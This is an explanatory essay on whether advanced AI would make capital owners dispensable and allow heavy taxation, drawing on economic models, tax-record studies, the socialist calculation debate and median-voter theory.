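# Would advanced AI make the rich economically dispensable and open the way to heavy taxation?

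## What is the argument that AI makes the rich dispensable?

Most writing about AI and the economy is about whether machines will replace workers and what would then happen to wages. Since about 2024, a smaller literature has appeared on whether AI could also replace capitalists. In a market economy the rich save, decide which firms and projects receive investment, and often found firms themselves. A common objection to taxing them heavily is that they would do less of this, leaving everyone poorer. But if AI systems could do this work instead, the rich would become dispensable, meaning that the economy could do without them in this role with no noticeable fall in output or growth. A democratic majority could then tax them much more heavily than it does today and give up very little.

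In this debate, "the rich" are capital owners, people whose income comes mainly from large holdings of firms, equipment, land or financial assets. The term includes an heir who lives on dividends but not a surgeon on a high salary.

The idea grew out of an argument for nearly the opposite conclusion. In December 2024 the writer Rudolf Laine published an essay on capital, advanced AI and human ambition, and the blogger Scott Alexander replied a few weeks later in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025). In Alexander's summary, Laine expected AI to do all work, including founding companies, which would close the usual routes from poverty to wealth. Everyone would have about equally good AI investment advisers, so every fortune would grow at about the same rate and the order of rich and poor would freeze. Alexander doubted this for several reasons, one of which was that voters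 may oppose wealth taxes while growth depends on capitalism but be less generous to "immortal unemployed plutocrats". He thought it "pretty likely" that governments would step in.

In November 2025 a blogger who writes as Philosophy bear (2025) stated the idea in the title of an essay, "Capitalist strategy when capital doesn't need capitalists anymore", and remarked that few people had considered that capitalists might become redundant. In December, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) revisited the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth concentrates indefinitely unless wars, spendthrift heirs or strong redistribution interrupt it. They held that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about an automated future.

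By New Year these essays had fed a popular worry in Silicon Valley that anyone who failed to get rich in the next few years would belong to a "permanent underclass". In his post *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander made fun of this worry and named Laine, Philosophy bear, and Trammell and Patel as its inspirations.

Proposals to tax the owners of AI predate the argument that AI makes the rich dispensable. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, predicted in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) that power would shift from labour to capital, and he wanted to tax companies and land so that everyone could share the proceeds. He was writing about why the public would need the money, while the newer question is whether the owners could still refuse to pay.

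### Capital, and who owns it

Capital is everything productive apart from human labour, such as the chair and scissors in a barber's shop, the machines in a factory, or a data centre. The capital share is the part of national income that goes to capital's owners rather than to workers. It equals rK/Y, where K is the stock of capital, r is the yearly income from each unit of it, and Y is national income. Trammell and Patel put the share in developed countries at 20 to 40 percent historically, with a recent rise to as much as 44 percent in the American nonfarm business sector.

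In the past, the share has mostly not risen when the rich accumulated more capital, because r falls as K grows. A third hammer adds little when a carpenter has two hands. Each new hammer lowers the earnings of the others and raises the carpenter's pay, because labour becomes scarcer relative to hammers. Economists call capital and labour complements in this situation. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies which found that machines have been a poor substitute for workers, at least in the United States.

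Full automation would remove what limits capital's share of income. Suppose a worker and a robot each make one unit of output a year and neither needs the other. With 100 workers and 100 robots, the robots' owners receive half of all income. With 100 workers and 9,900 robots, they receive 99 percent, although each worker still earns one unit. Capital's share approaches 100 percent as more robots are added.

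The condition can fail if people still want even one important service that only people can provide, because spending then shifts to that service and labour's share of income may even rise. Machines need not do every job, though. Some audiences may always prefer a human violinist, but the condition still holds if machines offer a close enough substitute for each good and service that buyers do not shift their spending to the human version as the machine version gets cheap.

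Other economists doubt that capital's share of income would reach 100 percent. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, January 2026) points out that capital would always have to earn more than depreciation plus the return savers demand for waiting, however much of it accumulates. A shortage of land could break that condition. So could technical progress, because new chips make older ones worth less and investors want compensation for the loss. This is a good objection, but the argument about taxation doesn't require a share of 100 percent, since a share of 80 percent would already give owners most of national income.

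A high capital share also does not by itself make the rich dispensable. It makes the machines essential to production, but the argument depends entirely on whether they would run as well under a different owner.

Few people own capital today. Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. For the United States, they give 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If everyone who owns wealth held the same mix of assets and all income went to owners of capital, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

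The kinds of assets people own make the inequality worse. Homes make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a cheap house contributes nothing to an automated economy. As of 2023, the wealthiest 1 percent of households owned 54 percent of publicly traded shares, the next 9 percent owned 39 percent, the next 40 percent owned 6 percent, and the bottom half owned 1 percent. Private firms, which small investors can hardly buy into, have grown from 8 percent of corporate capital in 2000 to 19 percent.

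A flat tax on public shares would therefore draw 93 percent of its revenue from a tenth of households. It may still be harder to pass than this suggests, because 58 percent of Americans own some stock, and those with small holdings may not feel that they gain from the tax.

### Four ways to tax a fortune

Taxes on the rich fall on different things, and the differences between them would grow in an automated economy. An heir might own $10 million in shares, receive 5 percent a year in dividends ($500,000), and spend $200,000 of that. The tax rates below are hypothetical.

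| Tax | What it falls on | The heir's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth tax, 2% | The value of all assets, every year | $200,000 a year |
| Capital income tax, 40% | Dividends, interest, rents and gains | $200,000 a year |
| Consumption tax, 40% | Spending | $80,000 a year, more if spending rises |
| Inheritance tax, 40% | What passes to the next generation | Nothing until death, then $4 million if the fortune has not changed |

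With a 5 percent return, the wealth tax and the capital income tax cost the heir the same. But Trammell and Patel expect returns under full automation to be many times higher. At 50 percent the heir's dividends come to $5 million. The wealth tax now takes 4 percent of that and the capital income tax still takes 40. A wealth tax that sounds radical in 2026 could be trivial in such a world. (A government could also impose a capital levy, a one-off tax on existing wealth.)

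Trammell and Patel think taxes on capital income and on consumption are roughly equivalent in the long run, because owners eventually spend what they invest. They still prefer to tax capital itself, because owners who expect a consumption tax to lapse can delay their spending until it does, and because a consumption tax doesn't change who owns the machines or holds any power that comes with owning them. They would also tax large inheritances heavily and subsidise small ones, since people care less about the money they leave than about the money they will use.

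Governments may have little choice but to rely on taxing capital. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) divide the transition into two stages. In the first, labour's role shrinks, so a tax on wages loses its base, but people remain the main consumers. In the second, autonomous AI systems produce most of what has economic value and also use a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption, so a tax on human spending would miss more and more of the economy.

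### The argument in steps

Put together, the case for heavy taxation runs as follows.

1. Capital owners escape heavy taxation largely because the economy depends on what they do: they save, allocate capital among firms and projects, and found new firms.
2. AI systems will come to do this work at least as well.
3. Taxing capital owners heavily will then cost little in lost output.
4. A majority of voters, who own little capital, will want to do it.
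5. The majority will still rule: elections will decide the tax law and the state will be able to enforce it.

In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* (June 2026), the blogger Fernando Borretti argues that owners become useless. He describes a pyramid in which machines at the bottom do all the work, the state at the top enforces property rights, and a thin layer of shareholders in between is "materially unnecessary". If the state took their shares, he argues, some entries in a database would change and the same AI systems would carry on with the same jobs the next morning.

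The standard reply is that countries that respect property do better than countries that confiscate it. Borretti accepts that this was true in the past, because people ran the companies and staffed the laboratories, and people work less hard when they expect to lose the proceeds. An obedient machine's output doesn't depend on who keeps the proceeds.

That seems right, but it doesn't fully support the five steps. Borretti openly assumes from the start that AI can do all mental and physical work better and more cheaply than people. And in the story, a government fighting for survival in a war carries out the confiscation without a vote. Owners could be dispensable to a state even if the majority has no say in it.

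Trammell and Patel think that "as long as democracy lasts", the shift from labour to capital should make redistribution easier, for two reasons. The more important one is that society will no longer have to let people keep a large share of their earnings to encourage hard work and enterprise. If software does the entrepreneur's work, taxing its owner won't discourage any entrepreneur. The other reason is that people consider inequality from capital, especially from inheritance, less just than inequality from work. A government might therefore level capital incomes without setting a precedent for violating personal rights more generally.

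Both reasons are plausible, but neither shows that heavy taxation would do little economic harm. An AI system can choose the investments and run the firm, but somebody still has to save what the firm invests. Trammell and Patel make the best case that redistribution would be politically easy, yet they expect a capital tax to slow growth more than it does now, because growth would depend on saving. They also expect owners to move new investment abroad more easily.

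The majority might not want to take much. Alexander, in *Open Thread 415*, calculated that after hundredfold growth, redistributing 1 percent of wealth would keep people without savings as well off as they are today. American governments already redistribute about 25 percent of income, and charity redistributes another 2 percent. Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, similarly argues that the remedies for inequality and insecurity already exist and that productive technology makes them easier to carry out.

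This is reassuring about poverty, but it weakens the prediction of heavy taxes. If a small levy makes everyone comfortable, voters will go further only if they resent a fixed hierarchy or fear what the people at the top of it could do. Alexander's forecast relies on the resentment. Taxes could satisfy it without outright confiscation, by holding the growth of fortunes below that of the economy. A fortune that grows 2 percentage points a year more slowly than the economy loses half its relative size in about 35 years.

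The people who rely on the assumption that majorities would still rule have argued for it less than for their other assumptions. Alexander states it as a condition. Trammell and Patel's forecast of runaway inequality assumes the reverse, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Dos Capital*. He lists among the forecast's premises that governments do little progressive redistribution and respect private property without limit, forever. The legal scholar Peter Salib defends democracy's prospects more fully in *Liberalism Forever* (2026). He argues that the standard arguments for markets and democratic government largely survive advanced AI, and that pessimists underestimate the institutions that have steered liberal societies past earlier predictions of crisis.

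### The counterargument in the same form

The pessimists can take the same five steps and change the names.

1. Ordinary people have political power largely because owners and rulers depend on what they do: they work, fight and staff the offices of the state.
2. AI systems will come to do this work at least as well.
3. Ignoring or repressing ordinary people will then cost little.
4. Capital owners, or a ruler, will want to do it, if only to escape the taxes a majority would impose.
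5. Whoever commands the machines will be able to do it, because strikes, revolts and elections will no longer stop them.

Much of this was already in Laine's essay. In Alexander's summary, modern states share wealth partly out of self-interest. National power needs a strong economy, a strong economy needs an educated and fairly free population, and such a population demands the vote and then a share of the wealth. But an economy that runs on cheap AI labour can be strong without an educated and free population. Trammell and Patel trace a similar line of thought to the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who connected the spread of democracy to the economic power of industrial workers who could organise. Trammell and Patel add that a ruling elite with a robotic army needs no popular support to put down a revolution. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) treats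 as a tail risk (unlikely but severe enough to study) the possibility that a radically concentrated economy breaks democratic institutions.

Trammell and Patel answer that power can come from being "sufficient for destruction" as well as from being necessary for production, and that AI may spread destructive ability widely. This is the weakest passage in their essay, because rulers would have a strong reason to watch and disarm a public that could threaten them with engineered viruses. They also admit that such blackmail is illegal now and that a society would have to find some tamer equivalent.

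Both arguments assume full automation, so which one holds may depend on the order in which jobs are automated. Choosing investments and managing companies is desk work, while replacing soldiers and police takes capable robots. Voters could therefore stop needing the rich some years before voters themselves become dispensable, which would favour the case for taxation if they acted in that time. But surveillance and administration are also desk work, so some of the work that makes voters necessary could be automated early too.

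The counterargument also treats owners and rulers as one group. The essay *against the permanent underclass* gives the example of the senators of the western Roman Empire, who helped reduce free citizens to dependent labourers and then lost their place as a ruling class to the military men who had protected them. Owners who relied on an armed state to escape the voters could lose their position in the same way if the state no longer had a use for them.

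Much may depend on whom AI models obey. Alexander suggested in January 2025 that someone in government check whether the models' written specifications require them to follow the company that made them or the United States government when the two conflict. He thought a polite letter from the White House could still settle the matter.

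## What do capital owners do for an economy, and could AI do it instead?

The case for heavy taxation depends on AI taking over what capital owners do for the economy. Owners do at least five things: they save, choose investments, found and run firms, supervise the managers they hire, and bear risk, because they lose their own money when a project fails. The owner of a car dealership may do all five. An heir who lives on dividends may only save and bear risk, and leave the rest to other people.

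People other than capital owners already do a great deal of this work. Salaried executives run almost every large listed company. An index fund buys all the shares in a market in proportion to their value, so its staff don't have to judge which ones are good, and by the end of 2023 index funds in the United States held slightly more money than actively managed funds. So when AI replaces a stockpicker or a chief executive, it often replaces an employee of the rich, which doesn't change how necessary the rich themselves are.

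### Saving and bearing risk

AI does least to replace owners as savers, because saving isn't a skill. For steel to go into a robot factory instead of a yacht, someone with a claim on it has to give up the yacht. Trammell and Patel cite evidence that the rich have historically saved a larger share of their income than the poor. But pension funds, companies and governments save too.

Suppose national income is 100 and owners receive 60, of which they spend 30 and invest 30. If the government takes the 30 they would have invested and gives it to people who spend all of it, that investment disappears. If the government instead uses the money to buy machines, as a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) might, investment doesn't fall. So a society can do without rich savers only if somebody else saves in their place.

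An economy also needs people to bear risk, but they need not be rich. Even if AI backs fewer bad projects, some will still fail, and someone will have to take the loss. A failure that costs $10 billion costs 10,000 owners $1 million each, or 330 million citizens about $30 each, so the public could bear the risk of any single project more comfortably than the rich do. Spreading the loss helps much less in a slump that hits every project at once, and a country whose citizens owned everything together would have to cut its payments to them in a bad year. Owners who stand to lose $1 million also have much more reason to examine a project closely than citizens who stand to lose $30.

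### Choosing investments

Rich people earn higher returns than others. This may be because they find better investments, in which case taxing their fortunes away would move money to people who invest it less well, at least until AI can choose investments better than either group. Or they may earn more by taking more risk, which an index fund could do with anybody's money. Scandinavian governments record household wealth in enough detail for economists to try to distinguish between these explanations.

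Using the balance sheets of Swedish residents, Bach, Calvet and Sodini (2020) found in *Rich Pickings* that expected returns rise with wealth and depend mainly on systematic risk, the market-wide risk that investors can't remove by diversifying. Households in the richest 0.01 percent could expect to beat a safe asset by about the equity premium, the extra return that shares pay for their risk, which is roughly what an index fund offers. In a 2015 draft, Bach and colleagues put the gap in returns on financial wealth between the top 1 percent and the median household at 4 percent a year, and found that skill and inside information explained very little of it. Their summary, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, gives the share of risky assets as 21 percent for the median household and 95 percent for the top 0.01 percent.

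The Norwegian results allow a larger role for talent. Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth*, used 12 years of tax records for the whole population and found that returns differ even among people who hold the same narrow class of asset. The split between safe and risky assets therefore can't fully explain the differences. An earlier version of the paper attributed 60 percent of the explained variation to a lasting individual component, meaning that some people earn higher returns year after year. Near the top of the wealth distribution, both this component and compensation for risk helped explain why richer people earned higher returns.

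Rich investors who keep earning higher returns may be talented, but they may also have a good private bank or access to deals that small investors never hear about. Some may be unremarkable at choosing shares but good at running their own companies. Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2019) note in *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century* that closely held firms play a key role in the high returns at the top in Norway.

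If everyone has about equally good AI advisers, as Laine expected, an individual's genius for investing will stop mattering. Trammell and Patel agree, but they allow that a trading firm with years of private knowledge might get more out of the same AI for a while. Large fortunes could also keep an advantage if the cost of good advice grows more slowly than the sum invested. But a public fund could have the same advantage, since it could be larger than any private fortune.

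But index funds can't do the job alone. They follow prices that other investors set by studying companies, and if everyone bought the index, nobody would do that research. Some person or machine has to do it, and AI is a plausible candidate because investment returns eventually show how good the research was.

### Founding and running firms

The best evidence that some rich people are hard to replace comes from American tax records. Smith and colleagues studied pass-through businesses, private firms whose profits are taxed as the owners' personal income. A typical firm owned by someone in the top 0.1 percent of earners has $20 million in sales and 100 employees, and might be a car dealer or a drinks distributor.

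Smith and colleagues studied 765 firms that had an owner die between 2005 and 2010. Each of these owners was under 65, held at least a fifth of the firm and had an income of more than $1 million the year before death. The researchers compared these firms with others in the same industry, with similar sales, whose owners were about as old and as rich but did not die. Profits in the two groups moved together until the deaths. Four years afterwards, the firms that had lost an owner were earning $20,591 less for each worker they had employed before the death, relative to the comparison firms, which earned $38,401. This was a fall of 54 percent. Because the owners who died had held an average of 65.7 percent of their firms, Smith and colleagues scaled the figure up and estimated that losing all of a firm's owners would reduce profits by 82 percent.

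Profits fell by a similar amount, 83 percent, at 5,312 firms whose owners retired, so the shock of a sudden death can't explain the result. But when owners aged 75 or older died, Smith and colleagues found no significant effect, presumably because few of them were still running their firms. This is the study's most useful finding for the question about AI, because it suggests that a firm can lose an owner who doesn't run it without much change in profits.

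The 82 percent doesn't measure lost output, because owners who run a pass-through firm have a tax reason to take their pay as profit instead of salary. Suppose such a firm makes $1 million a year in profit, and when the owner dies her family hires a manager for $600,000. Profit falls by 60 percent even though the firm sells as much as before. Smith and colleagues confirmed that the tax incentive matters by looking at companies that switched to pass-through status. These companies' wage bills immediately fell by about 2.3 percent of sales, while their profits rose by 1.7 percent of sales.

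The estimate also covers everything else that leaves with the owner, including contacts, reputation and a talent society wouldn't miss, extracting rents (taking a larger share without producing more). Studies of professional chief executives, which mostly measure what happens when one replaces another, find effects of 10 to 25 percent on operating profitability. Still, some of the damage is real, since firms that lost an owner were about 20 percentage points less likely to survive the next four years.

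These owners mostly supplied work, which AI can take over. A good enough system could set a dealership's prices and manage its stock. It would have more trouble replacing the owner's friendships with her best customers, though those may matter less once AI agents do the buying as well. Smith and colleagues also attribute 52 percent of the top 1 percent's income to human capital, meaning people's own abilities and connections rather than their assets. Many of today's high earners would therefore lose their income to automation, just as other workers would.

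AI may make founders more common before it makes them unnecessary. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, expects AI to let one person do work that used to take whole departments, and cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it on an innovation task. If founders do become more common, the economy will depend less on any particular rich founder well before it can do without human founders.

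People who bring new technology to market matter more than their fortunes suggest. In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States had kept only about 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Competitors copied them, prices fell, and customers got nearly all the rest. The figure is an average for firms and depends on assumptions about how fast profits erode, but even a rough version of it implies that a small loss of innovation could outweigh the revenue from taxing innovators heavily. At 2.2 percent, a tax that took their entire share would leave the public worse off if it reduced innovation by as little as 3 percent.

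That is a serious argument against taxing innovators heavily today. It would lose its force if AI could found the firms, because customers would get their 98 percent no matter who owned the AI. But the AI founders would have to be almost as good as the human ones, because the public could lose far more from reduced innovation than it could gain from the tax.

### Supervising managers, human or AI

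Companies need someone to notice when a manager is wasteful or dishonest and to act on it. In a family firm the owner does this. In a listed company directors and large shareholders do, some more diligently than others, and an index fund that holds thousands of companies has little reason to watch any one of them closely. AI could read every invoice in all of them, but it would still need someone to define good management and someone with the authority to act on what it found.

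An owner who can't follow what an AI manager is doing can't check its work. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Trammell and Patel's forecast implicitly assumes that people can make sensible investment decisions "in a world in which their minds are overmatched". Owners could use a second AI to check the first, but if both systems have the same blind spots, the second may miss the first one's mistakes.

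Anthropic ran into a small version of this in 2025 with Project Vend, an experiment in which its model Claude ran a little shop in the company's San Francisco office, choosing the stock, setting the prices and dealing with customers. At first the shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes at a loss and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. By the end of the year, with newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, the losses had mostly stopped. Putting an AI "chief executive" in charge of the AI shopkeeper helped less, because the chief executive was too lenient as well.

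That autumn, a company called Nof1 gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for about two weeks. Two made money and four lost it, including two that lost more than half. Results from two weeks of trading with borrowed money mostly reflect luck. The models in both experiments are also long out of date as of December 2026, so their mistakes don't show the limits of what AI can do now. The shop's recovery is more informative than its losses, because part of the fix was making the AI shopkeeper check its costs before quoting a price, the kind of rule human shopkeepers need too.

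### The socialist calculation debate

AI could plausibly take over choosing investments, running firms and much of the supervision. Private owners might still be needed, because somebody has to own the AI and the state might be a worse owner. Economists argued over a version of this question for most of the twentieth century, in the socialist calculation debate.

Ludwig von Mises opened the socialist calculation debate in 1920. As Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) summarize in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, he argued that genuine prices for capital goods can't form without private ownership of the means of production, and that a planner can't allocate those goods efficiently without such prices. For example, a planner might be able to build a sound bridge from either steel or concrete. The right choice depends on what else the country could make with the steel. In a market, the price of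 steel reflects those other uses because firms bid against each other for it. If the state owns all the steel and all the firms, there is no real bidding to set that price.

Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, replied in the 1930s that the state could find the prices by trial and error. *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024) describes his proposal, in which the planning board needed only to watch its warehouses, cutting the price of goods that piled up and raising the price of goods that ran out. For decades many economists thought Lange had won. In a chapter published posthumously in 1967, he dismissed even trial and error as old-fashioned. He wrote that a computer could solve the equations in under a second, and he called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age".

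Friedrich Hayek had meanwhile moved the argument from prices to knowledge. He wrote in 1945 that the data a planner needs never exist in one place. One person knows that a lorry is leaving half empty tomorrow, and another can hear that a machine is about to fail. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning people can use it but can't write it down, as a cyclist can't fully explain how to stay upright. Prices let people act on what they know without reporting it to anyone. Hayek later added that competition produces knowledge as well as spreading it, because nobody knows whether customers want a new product until a firm risks making it.

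János Kornai, who studied the planned economy of his native Hungary, noticed that socialist firms that lost money didn't close, because the state covered their losses with subsidies, tax relief and easy loans. He called this the soft budget constraint.

A state that funds projects will find it hard to abandon bad ones. Suppose it has spent $100 million on a factory that needs another $40 million and will then bring in only $60 million. Finishing the factory means losing $80 million in total, but abandoning it now would mean losing $100 million, so the state finishes it. Managers who expect this have no reason to turn down bad projects.

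### Which objections does AI answer?

AI bears most directly on Hayek's objection. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI weakens it in two ways. First, AI turns local and tacit knowledge into something a firm can copy and send, so Walmart's headquarters can learn from till records what only the shopkeeper used to know. Second, AI lets a single decision-maker take in far more of this knowledge at once.

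They build a model around cases such as a chain of cafés, in which either headquarters or the local managers can own the ovens. No contract can cover everything, so people put more effort into the business when ownership gives them something to fall back on if the two sides quarrel. Local ownership makes the managers try harder. Central ownership encourages headquarters and lets it coordinate the cafés. Let λ be the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of extra effort, and let α be the fraction of that value that a manager could still get without headquarters. With two cafés, central ownership is certain to be better if

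λ > 1 + 3α

If managers could get 20 percent of the value alone, coordination has to raise the value of effort by more than 60 percent. All this assumes that headquarters can learn what the managers know. If it can't, central ownership is always worse in the model, however large λ is, because headquarters can't use an oven well without knowing what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat this as Hayek's case. Once AI makes the knowledge transferable, the inequality applies again and central ownership may be better.

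Limited attention matters too. For a chain of N similar cafés of which headquarters can follow only K, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is still 20 percent. If headquarters can follow ten of them, λ has to exceed 12, which is unrealistic. If it can follow all 100, λ has to exceed only about 1.2. So AI could tip an industry towards central control even if all it did was let headquarters follow more sites.

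In a published comment on the paper, Goldfarb replies that the knowledge could just as well flow outwards from headquarters. Headquarters has its own tacit knowledge, about marketing and supply chains for example, and a café owner who got it from an AI system might no longer need to belong to a chain. He also has "quibbles" with the leap from a model of a firm to conclusions about Hayek and socialism. I think they are more than quibbles, because Walmart plans internally but buys and sells at prices set in markets it shares with competitors, and it would go bankrupt if it planned badly for long enough.

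Peter Boettke, an economist in Hayek's tradition, has argued against AI planning in several works, though without answering Brynjolfsson and Hitzig directly. With Candela and Truitt, he argues that firms can buy any computer a planner can, and that all the firms together will always use more knowledge than the planner. Boettke and Giguère's *Markets and Machines* (2026) argues that the information in prices is created by bargaining in real exchanges, so an algorithm can't collect it before those exchanges happen. An AI system that had studied every past price of lithium still wouldn't know what a new battery maker would pay for it tomorrow.

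Some people in the AI industry agree. In July 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines cited Hayek to argue that a centralised intelligence would face the same problem as central planning, because productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting". The blogger DBx (2026) quotes the passage and adds that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can.

These are good arguments against a single planner, but they don't show that the traders in a market have to be human or own what they trade. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, makes the stronger claim that neither AI nor careful planning can recreate the entrepreneurs who drive a market. This is a prediction about what AI will be able to do, and anyone who accepts the premise of full automation has already rejected it.

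Mises's objection is different because it concerns property. When a writer in the *Financial Times* suggested that a super-AI would "bury Hayek", the economist Saifedean Ammous replied that Hayek was the wrong target. He argues in *Ammous Debunking the AI Can Solve the Socialist Calculation Problem Nonsense* (Property and Freedom Society, 2026) that the trouble with socialism is that nobody can calculate profit and loss without an actual owner who faces real costs. More intelligence doesn't supply that owner. It also doesn't stop a government from rescuing a failing firm, so Kornai's problem remains too.

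### One owner, many AI entrepreneurs

Trammell and Patel suggest in a footnote how a state might own all the capital without planning anything. AI entrepreneurs would try out new products and compete and trade with each other in markets. Each would track only the prices and local facts that mattered to its own ventures. Citizens would receive cash and decide what to buy and how to vote, but would have no part in decisions about production.

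They don't want this, because owning capital brings power. But they say that without this concern "we might as well go fully communist", since pooling all capital would bring economies of scale.

The scheme deals well with Hayek's objection, because it could have as many decision-makers as a market has and its prices would still come from exchange. It answers Mises's objection only if people or machines can bid seriously with money that isn't theirs. Fund managers do, partly because clients leave when results are bad. An AI entrepreneur wouldn't need to want personal wealth, because its designers could train it to make its firm profitable. But something would still have to take money away from AI entrepreneurs that got bad results, as clients do when they leave a fund.

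Someone also has to choose the goal. Profit is the natural candidate, but it is an awkward goal when firms share a single owner. Two steelmakers owned by the same state would earn the most for it by agreeing to charge a monopoly price, and the price of steel would then no longer reflect the cost of making it. To keep prices in line with costs, the state would have to tell each firm to maximise its own profit, forbid deals between them, and then leave them alone. A government facing an election would be tempted to interfere, perhaps to get cheap electricity that year or a factory in a marginal constituency. Mowshowitz similarly argues that under heavy taxes on capital, the robots may work just as hard, but whoever directs them will use them for different ends.

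Private savers now decide much of what an economy invests. In the footnote's economy, prices also wouldn't determine how much to invest, and citizens make no decisions about production, so a parliament or an official would have to decide how much of each year's output became new machines and how much became cash for voters.

Closing failing firms would be even harder. Boettke and colleagues stress that in a market, a firm that keeps making losses eventually can't pay for its inputs and has to leave the business. With a single owner, someone would need the courage to stop the firm's funding.

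One common reason for a government to rescue a failing firm is to save voters' jobs, and full automation would remove that reason. But the state would still have the same financial reason to finish the half-built factory. A government could try to commit itself against rescues by dividing the nation's capital among a few hundred AI-run funds, letting them compete to finance entrepreneurs, forbidding the treasury to top any of them up, and closing every fund that lost half its money. That might work quite well as long as the government kept to these rules, but if it changed them, nobody outside the government would own anything they could use to resist.

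Heavy taxation doesn't require state ownership of everything. A government can take most of the income from capital and leave the shares in private hands, and shareholders can still dismiss bad managers and let bad firms fail. They will have less reason to do this if they keep only a small part of the gain, but AI could reduce the effort it takes. Full state ownership is useful mainly as an extreme case, because it shows which of the owners' functions remain once AI does the work that requires intelligence.

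Even if AI can replace owners as allocators of capital, they may still matter in two ways. The first is as savers, since an economy that takes owners' savings and spends them will have fewer machines, however well AI places the ones it has. The second is as a check on the state, because money that the government doesn't control can pay for newspapers, lawyers and opposition parties. Private money can also corrupt government. The investor Paul Graham, whom Mowshowitz quotes, complains that technology billionaires have lately used theirs to tilt elections, pay for pardons and buy up news media. It is debatable whether private fortunes restrain governments more than they corrupt them, but AI can't replace them as a restraint, because an AI system that the state owns and directs can't check the state.

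## Why do democracies not tax the rich more heavily already?

Thomas Macaulay and Karl Marx agreed on little, but both expected workers to confiscate property once they could vote. Workers got the vote and mostly did not confiscate it. The political scientist Michael Wallerstein spent much of his early career studying why, as Frieden and Przeworski recount in *General Introduction*, the opening chapter of his selected papers.

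Democracies may spare the rich because the economy needs them, because voters think high taxes are unfair, or because politicians want the rich to pay for their campaigns. The case for heavy taxation under AI depends on the first reason, which would no longer hold if AI made the rich dispensable. AI could leave the other two in place or even strengthen them.

### The tax the median voter would choose

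*A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (Meltzer and Richard, 1981) provides the standard model of how voters set taxes. In this model, everyone pays the same percentage of their income, and the government divides the revenue equally. People with below-average incomes get back more than they pay. Most voters are in this position because a few very high incomes pull the average above the median. Poorer voters want a higher rate than richer voters do, so under majority rule the voter with the median income decides the rate.

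If taxes did no damage, that person would choose a tax rate of 100 percent. In the model she chooses a lower rate, because higher taxes lead people to work less, which leaves less income to share.

A simplified version, based on the one in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (2013), by Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, makes the trade-off easy to calculate. Let t be the tax rate and m the median income divided by the mean income. Let k measure the efficiency cost, meaning the output lost because people save, invest or work differently to avoid the tax. If the loss is kt²/2 of national income, the median voter ends up with this fraction of the mean income:

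(1 − t)m + t − kt²/2

Raising the rate a little gains her 1 − m and costs her kt. She stops where the two are equal:

t = (1 − m)/k

The rate can't go above 100 percent or below zero. The values below are illustrative.

| m | k | Chosen tax rate | National income lost | Median income, before and after (mean before tax = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 30% | 4.5% | 0.70 → 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 60% | 9% | 0.70 → 0.79 |
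| 0.1 | 1 | 90% | 40.5% | 0.10 → 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 0.10 → 0.75 |

AI could raise the chosen tax rate by lowering k, if owners become dispensable, or by lowering m, if wages collapse while owners' incomes soar.

The effect of m is easy to overlook. With m at 0.1 and k still at 1, the tax destroys two-fifths of national income, and the median voter chooses it anyway because her own income rises fivefold. A majority that had lost its wages might therefore tax owners very heavily while it still needed them. Dispensability makes heavy taxes cheaper, but the prediction doesn't strictly require it. (Whether k would fall is uncertain too, since a tax that slows the building of machines may cost far more over 20 years than over one.)

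The value of m depends on the middle voter's position, which isn't the same as inequality. Acemoglu and colleagues compare two societies, each with a mean income of 4. In the first, a third of the people have an income of 2, a third have 3 and a third have 7. In the second, the incomes are 0, 4 and 8. With k at 1, the first society chooses a tax of 25 percent. The second is more unequal, but its middle voter has the mean income and chooses no tax.

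An automated country whose middle class lived comfortably on pension funds could behave like the second society. Meltzer and Richard left capital out of their model, but they noted that a pensioner with a large income from property would want to tax wages and not property.

### What voters have actually done

Real democracies don't follow the model closely. *Equal Treatment and the Inelasticity of Tax Policy to Rising Inequality* points out that inequality in the United States rose for four decades while tax rates on the wealthy fell. *Does the median voter model explain the size of government?* used data on American states from 1979 to 1991 and found little evidence that more unequal incomes led to more redistribution.

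Democracy does seem to raise taxes. Acemoglu and colleagues compared countries that became democratic with countries that did not, using data on 184 countries from 1960 to 2010. They found that democracy increased tax revenue as a share of GDP by about 16 percent in the long run, which would raise revenue from 20 percent of GDP to a little over 23. But they found no robust effect on inequality.

Poor data on inequality may be part of the explanation. The middle class may also use its votes to tax both the rich and the poor for its own benefit. Democracy can also create new inequality. When apartheid ended, some black South Africans could enter professions and businesses that had excluded them, and their incomes probably rose faster than those of other black South Africans.

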